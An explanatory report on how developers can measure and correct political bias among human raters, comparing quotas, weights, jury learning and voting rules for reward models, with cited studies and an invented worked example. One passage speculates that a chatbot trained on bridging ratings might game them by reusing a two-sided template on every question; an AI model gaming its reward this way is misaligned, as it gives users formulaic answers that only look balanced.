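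Even when a quota is filled, conservatives who do online tasks for money may not resemble other conservatives. A balanced crowd also still favours one party if that party's supporters are more biased than the other's, as Republicans were in the party experiment by Enock and colleagues.

To fill a quota, developers have to ask people about their politics, and the question they ask determines who counts as being on which side. Resnick and colleagues counted people as liberal only if they leaned both liberal and Democratic. Stray and colleagues asked about the issue itself, such as whether abortion should be legal, because people don't always agree with their party.

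Recording raters' political views lets a developer measure bias, though it doesn't remove it. In *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks*, Draws, La Barbera and colleagues reanalysed the judgements of 200 crowd workers on 180 political statements. Workers generally rated statements as truer than fact-checkers had, and Republicans did so more than others. Workers were also slightly more generous to statements that matched their own politics, so on average they judged other parties' statements more accurately than their own party's. These findings are exploratory and come from a small group, but the analysis was possible only because the workers' politics had been recorded.

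A cap on each person's ratings keeps a few very active raters from dominating. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, the median participant rated 14 articles, while a few rated nearly every article in the study. But a cap can upset a quota that requires equal numbers of ratings from each side. Suppose 40 liberals rate 10 articles each and 20 conservatives rate 20 each, for 400 ratings per side. A cap of 12 would leave the liberals with 400 ratings and the conservatives with 240, so the developer would have to recruit more conservatives. There is little evidence on caps. Nudo and colleagues removed all of X's busiest raters in their simulations, which is a much blunter measure.

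In the abortion experiments, the gap in flagging was much smaller when participants saw attacks on both sides together, and mixing a feed this way costs almost nothing. A developer could similarly have each annotator judge chatbot answers to matching questions about both parties, although the experiments used hostile comments instead.

### Looking for evidence before rating

Resnick and colleagues tested whether people judge news more fairly after looking at evidence. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group opened each article and rated how misleading it was. The second also had to search the web and submit a link to the best evidence they found. The third read links that the second group submitted, including those most popular among liberals and among conservatives.

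The researchers then calculated the correlation across articles between the average liberal and average conservative ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They also counted how many laypeople were needed to predict a journalist's rating as well as one or more other journalists could.

| | No research | Own search | Links found by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal–conservative correlation, all articles | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
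| Same, political articles in the first of two collections | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Laypeople needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Laypeople needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Laypeople needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

Evidence brought the two sides closer together, especially on the political articles in the first collection, which Allen and colleagues had used to compare laypeople with fact-checkers. In the second collection, made up of popular news stories, the correlation barely changed (0.83, 0.83 and 0.85). The correlation would also have been just as high if conservatives had rated every article one point less misleading than liberals did, because a correlation isn't affected by a constant gap.

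Resnick and colleagues found that people who read the same links agreed more with each other, but larger groups predicted journalists' ratings better when each person had searched alone. They suggest that shared links lead to shared mistakes, which averaging doesn't cancel out.

The study paid 50 cents for a rating without research and a dollar for one with research. By the figures in the table, matching one journalist would cost $4 with either eight raters who did no research or four who did. Matching two journalists would cost $8 with eight raters who did research, while even 54 raters who did none, at $27, would not be enough.

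Some of the improvement may have come from the searchers being more diligent, rather than from the search task itself. Only 28% of those assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who did no research. But 39% of the group given ready-made links qualified, and their ratings also became less partisan, so diligence probably isn't the whole explanation.

All the ratings came weeks or months after publication, when corrections were easier to find. If platforms relied on such searches, propagandists could also plant evidence for raters to find.

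### Mixed pairs and visible party labels

Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, tested mixing the two sides earlier, while people were still writing. They recruited 432 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2023. Each participant had seven minutes to write a note on one of 40 political posts, then 13 minutes to agree on a joint version with a partner in a chat. Some pairs shared a party and others were mixed. In half of the conditions, the chat names showed each person's party ("Democrat 1"), and in the other half they were neutral.

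Three doctoral students from outside the US, acting as experts, rated the notes for helpfulness on a ten-point scale. Individual notes averaged 2.9 and joint notes 3.4. Another 1,610 people, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, found the joint notes a smaller improvement.

On Republican posts, experts found that mixed pairs improved on their individual notes by 0.78 points, while pairs of Republicans improved by only 0.11. The make-up of the pair made no significant difference on Democratic posts.

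Party labels removed most or all of the benefit of working together:

| Change from individual to joint notes, as rated by | Party hidden | Party shown |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | +0.76 | +0.16 |
| Democrats | +0.45 | –0.05 |
| Republicans | +0.54 | –0.04 |

Juncosa and colleagues suspect that people who knew their partner's party stereotyped each other and communicated less openly. This explanation fits mixed pairs best, but when the experts' ratings were broken down by type of pair and post, the only statistically significant drop was among pairs of Democrats writing about Democratic posts. Perhaps the party labels made these pairs see the task as defending their side.

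The benefit of collaboration itself is less certain. Participants always wrote the joint notes second, and nobody revised a note alone for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from having more time to revise. The researchers also discarded notes from pairs who couldn't agree, which may have removed the least successful mixed pairs. In a supplementary table, individuals score higher than pairs in most groups, which contradicts the main results, possibly because of a labelling error.

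The safest lesson for anyone collecting ratings is to record raters' politics without showing them to other raters. Joint work would be expensive for chatbot feedback because each judgement would take two people's time. The experiment also tested writing rather than rating.

### Weights and juries

When one camp has supplied too many ratings, a developer can correct the balance afterwards with weights:

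Weight = camp's share of the target population / camp's share of the ratings

If one camp supplied 75% of the ratings and should count for 50%, each of its ratings gets a weight of 0.67 and each of the other camp's gets a weight of 2. This is simpler than reweighting flags, because the developer knows both shares and doesn't have to estimate anyone's chance of flagging. Weighting reduces precision, though, and by a standard approximation, 100 ratings weighted this way carry as much information as 75 unweighted ones. It also doubles the influence of any oddities among the few raters from the smaller camp.

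In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier whose operator can set the balance of viewpoints for each decision. They trained a model to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The operator then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six Democrats and six Republicans. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit those seats, predicts their ratings and combines the results into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

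Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the original dataset, and these juries changed 14% of the classifications. Their system also predicted individual jurors' ratings more accurately than a conventional model, with an average error of 0.62 compared with 1.05.

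The 14% figure shows that the choice of jurors matters, but it doesn't measure whether the new verdicts were fairer. Jury learning also needs a dataset that records who gave each rating, and developers lose that information when they store only the majority's label. An operator could fill the jury with members of one party as easily as balance it.

None of this stops raters from lying to gain influence. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a method called Median-of-MLEs that makes such manipulation less rewarding. The name suggests that it takes a median, which a few extreme values shift far less than they can shift an average.

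### Three pooling rules and three winners

Every reward model applies a voting rule, even if nobody chose it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, under ideal conditions, the usual Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the *Borda count*, an 18th-century voting method. It favours answers acceptable to many people, and critics have long objected that it rewards blandness.

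Many developers first reduce the ratings of each pair of answers to the majority's choice. The model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. A 51% majority therefore counts as much as a unanimous one.

Other rules give a smaller camp more protection. *MaxMin-RLHF*, described in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), trains a separate reward model for each group and trains the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. A bridging reward would use something like the note intercept. In a simple case with two camps, the intercept ranks answers by the average of the camps' approval rates.

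The invented example below applies simple versions of these rules to three answers. The larger camp supplies 75% of the ratings.

| Answer | Larger camp approves | Smaller camp approves | Majority rule: all raters | Worst-off group: lower rate | Bridging: average of the camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues the larger camp's case | 90% | 20% | 72.5% | 20% | 55% |
| Covers both cases, with more on the larger camp's | 75% | 50% | 68.8% | 50% | 62.5% |
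| Sticks to points that few people dispute | 55% | 60% | 56.3% | 55% | 57.5% |

Majority rule rewards the partisan answer, bridging rewards the answer that covers both cases, and the worst-off-group rule rewards the cautious answer.

Bridging still lets strong support in one camp offset rejection in the other. If 100% of the larger camp and 30% of the smaller one approved of the partisan answer, its average would be 65% and it would win. The worst-off-group rule prevents this, but it relies heavily on the group with the least data. With 25 raters in the smaller camp, the margin of error on its 50% approval is about 20 points, so its preference for the third answer over the second could easily be chance. *SharedRep-RLHF* is meant to reduce this problem by learning what the groups' preferences have in common.

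A developer could also train the model to reproduce the spread of opinion rather than a single view. If 60% of people favour a policy, the model would favour it in about 60% of its answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have tried to do this. One earlier system combines models that simulate different communities, such as Democrats and Republicans, and weights each by its community's share of the population. Reproducing the spread of opinion would suit a model that simulates a survey better than it would suit a chatbot, because a user who asks a chatbot once gets one answer, and chance would determine its political slant.

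### Tests on language models

In the most relevant training experiment, Ali and colleagues pooled the toxicity ratings from their gender study in five ways and trained their models on each version.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | –0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | –0.229 |
| Majority rating | –0.158 |
| One person's rating | –0.146 |
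| Only answers on which everyone agreed | –0.039 |

The last version discarded the answers that raters disagreed about, roughly 85% of the total, which may explain much of its poor result. Majority voting's weaker result probably comes from losing the minority's views and not just from having fewer labels, because averaging also leaves only one label per answer and worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. The experiment measured toxicity, so it can't show which method treats the two parties more equally.

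*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) measured how well models matched the preferences of different demographic groups. On a ranking task, a baseline trained on the population's average preferences had average alignment scores of 0.31 to 0.50, depending on the measure. Rewards based on the Borda count produced the highest average of any method, 0.61.

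*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) moves the vote to when the chatbot answers. The chatbot drafts several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Each personal model is a different mix of a few shared components, and earlier research cited by Freedman found that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's mix. Both the jury's make-up and the voting rule substantially affected the outcome. But the jurors were simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, so the test provides little evidence about today's Democrats and Republicans.

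Bridging rewards have little track record outside note writing. Even there, Miller and colleagues don't make clear whether X used the kind that Li and colleagues proposed. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards chatbots for political balance, giving the highest reward to answers in the middle of a five-point bias scale. However, an AI judge assigns the scores, so the method depends on how that judge scores balance, not on approval from both camps.

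Stray and colleagues come closest to testing what a bridging reward would favour. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. They collected five chatbots' default answers to each of 200 questions based on Reddit posts, along with answers written for one side or for both. The balanced version gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree.

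On each of the 20 issues, at least one answer had high approval from both sides. The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than five percentage points on average. People's approval of these answers was also less than ten points below their approval of answers that argued for their own side. The default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama were more popular with liberals on average, while Grok's were not.

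These results make a bridging reward look feasible for political questions, since an answer can score highly without being one that everyone merely tolerates. But participants rated existing answers, and nobody trained a model on the ratings. A model trained to maximise those ratings might use the same two-paragraph template for every question, including those without two reasonable sides.

### Which population, and how many camps

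Correcting an imbalance in feedback requires deciding whose views the feedback should represent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors reflects an implicit voting rule, not society's preferences. But "society" could mean a country's voters, a chatbot's users or everyone its answers affect.

The choice of weights can decide which answer wins. In the example with three answers, the partisan one has the highest weighted approval if the first camp makes up more than two thirds of the target population. If its share is between one third and two thirds, the answer covering both cases wins, and if it is below one third, the cautious answer wins. Weighting the camps equally is also a political choice, because it gives each member of a small camp more influence than each member of a large one. Stray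 and colleagues accept that some people may prefer approval in proportion to each side's size. The moderators in the jury experiment instead gave more seats to groups that online abuse often targets.

Two camps may also be too few. A libertarian might side with conservatives on taxes and with liberals on drugs, and someone's religion or region may matter more than their party. Defining the sides separately for each issue, as Stray and colleagues did, solves part of this problem. In their data, even Grok's lean changed direction from issue to issue.

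*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that needs no predefined camps. Any group can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it. A group with 30% of the voters needs to agree on 70% of the alternatives, while a group with 60% needs only 40%. This protects minorities that nobody has labelled, but the result depends on which alternatives are available, so whoever generates them gains influence. In tests with preferences simulated by ChatGPT, common voting methods sometimes chose statements that a sizeable group would have blocked. Nobody has yet shown that the rule works as a training reward.

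All the methods that use camps raise a privacy problem. EU data protection law gives political opinions special protection, and raters could be harassed or lose work if the data leaked. Jury learning is especially sensitive because it builds a model of each person's judgements. Community Notes lets contributors use aliases, but its algorithm still infers their viewpoints. Developers could store a random identifier and a broad camp label instead of a name and detailed answers. That would be enough for quotas, caps and weights, but not for defining sides separately for each issue.

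### Questions of fact and questions of value

Giving both camps equal influence can do harm when one of them is wrong about a fact. Raters who believed that Los Angeles had left out a candidate's votes did not deserve as much influence as people who had checked the county's records. A chatbot rewarded for satisfying both groups might learn to be vague about the count.

Resnick and colleagues offer a simple model that helps explain the difference:

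Judgement = truth + group offset + individual noise

The *group offset* is whatever moves a whole group's average away from the truth, such as bias or lack of expertise. Adding raters reduces the noise but not the offset. Among people who had searched for evidence, the correlation between two individuals' ratings was 0.47. It rose to 0.94 between the averages of two random groups of 18, but only to 0.88 between the averages of 18 liberals and 18 conservatives.

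On a factual question, such as whether the climate is warming, a group's offset from the truth is an error, and the remedy is better evidence. On a question of value, such as whether to tax carbon, there may be no true answer. The difference between the groups then reflects what people want, and a single "correct" label would erase that information. Stray and colleagues deliberately limited their definition of neutrality to questions of value.

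Many answers contain both factual claims and value judgments. An answer about a carbon tax, for example, may state how much the tax would cut emissions and discuss whether it is fair to poorer households. A developer could check the factual claims against evidence first and apply a bridging rule only to the answers that pass. This would exclude falsehoods even when they are popular, while still requiring accurate answers to treat both sides' values fairly.

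Raters may find it hard to separate whether an answer is accurate from whether they like it. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people's ratings of approval, fairness, bias and inclusion were strongly correlated, and the researchers cite similar findings on news, where judgements of accuracy were also correlated with the other ratings. People who dislike an answer may therefore call it inaccurate, so one group should probably rate approval and another check facts, with the fact-checkers required to cite their evidence.

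People would then question the fact-checkers' politics. Resnick and colleagues found that, among people who had searched for evidence, it took about two liberals or more than five conservatives to match one journalist. The liberals may have been better informed, or they may have shared the journalists' biases, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which. A developer could have people from both sides examine the cited evidence and record where they still disagree. More research may settle disputes about what the evidence shows, but if people accept the evidence and still disagree about what to do, their disagreement is about values.
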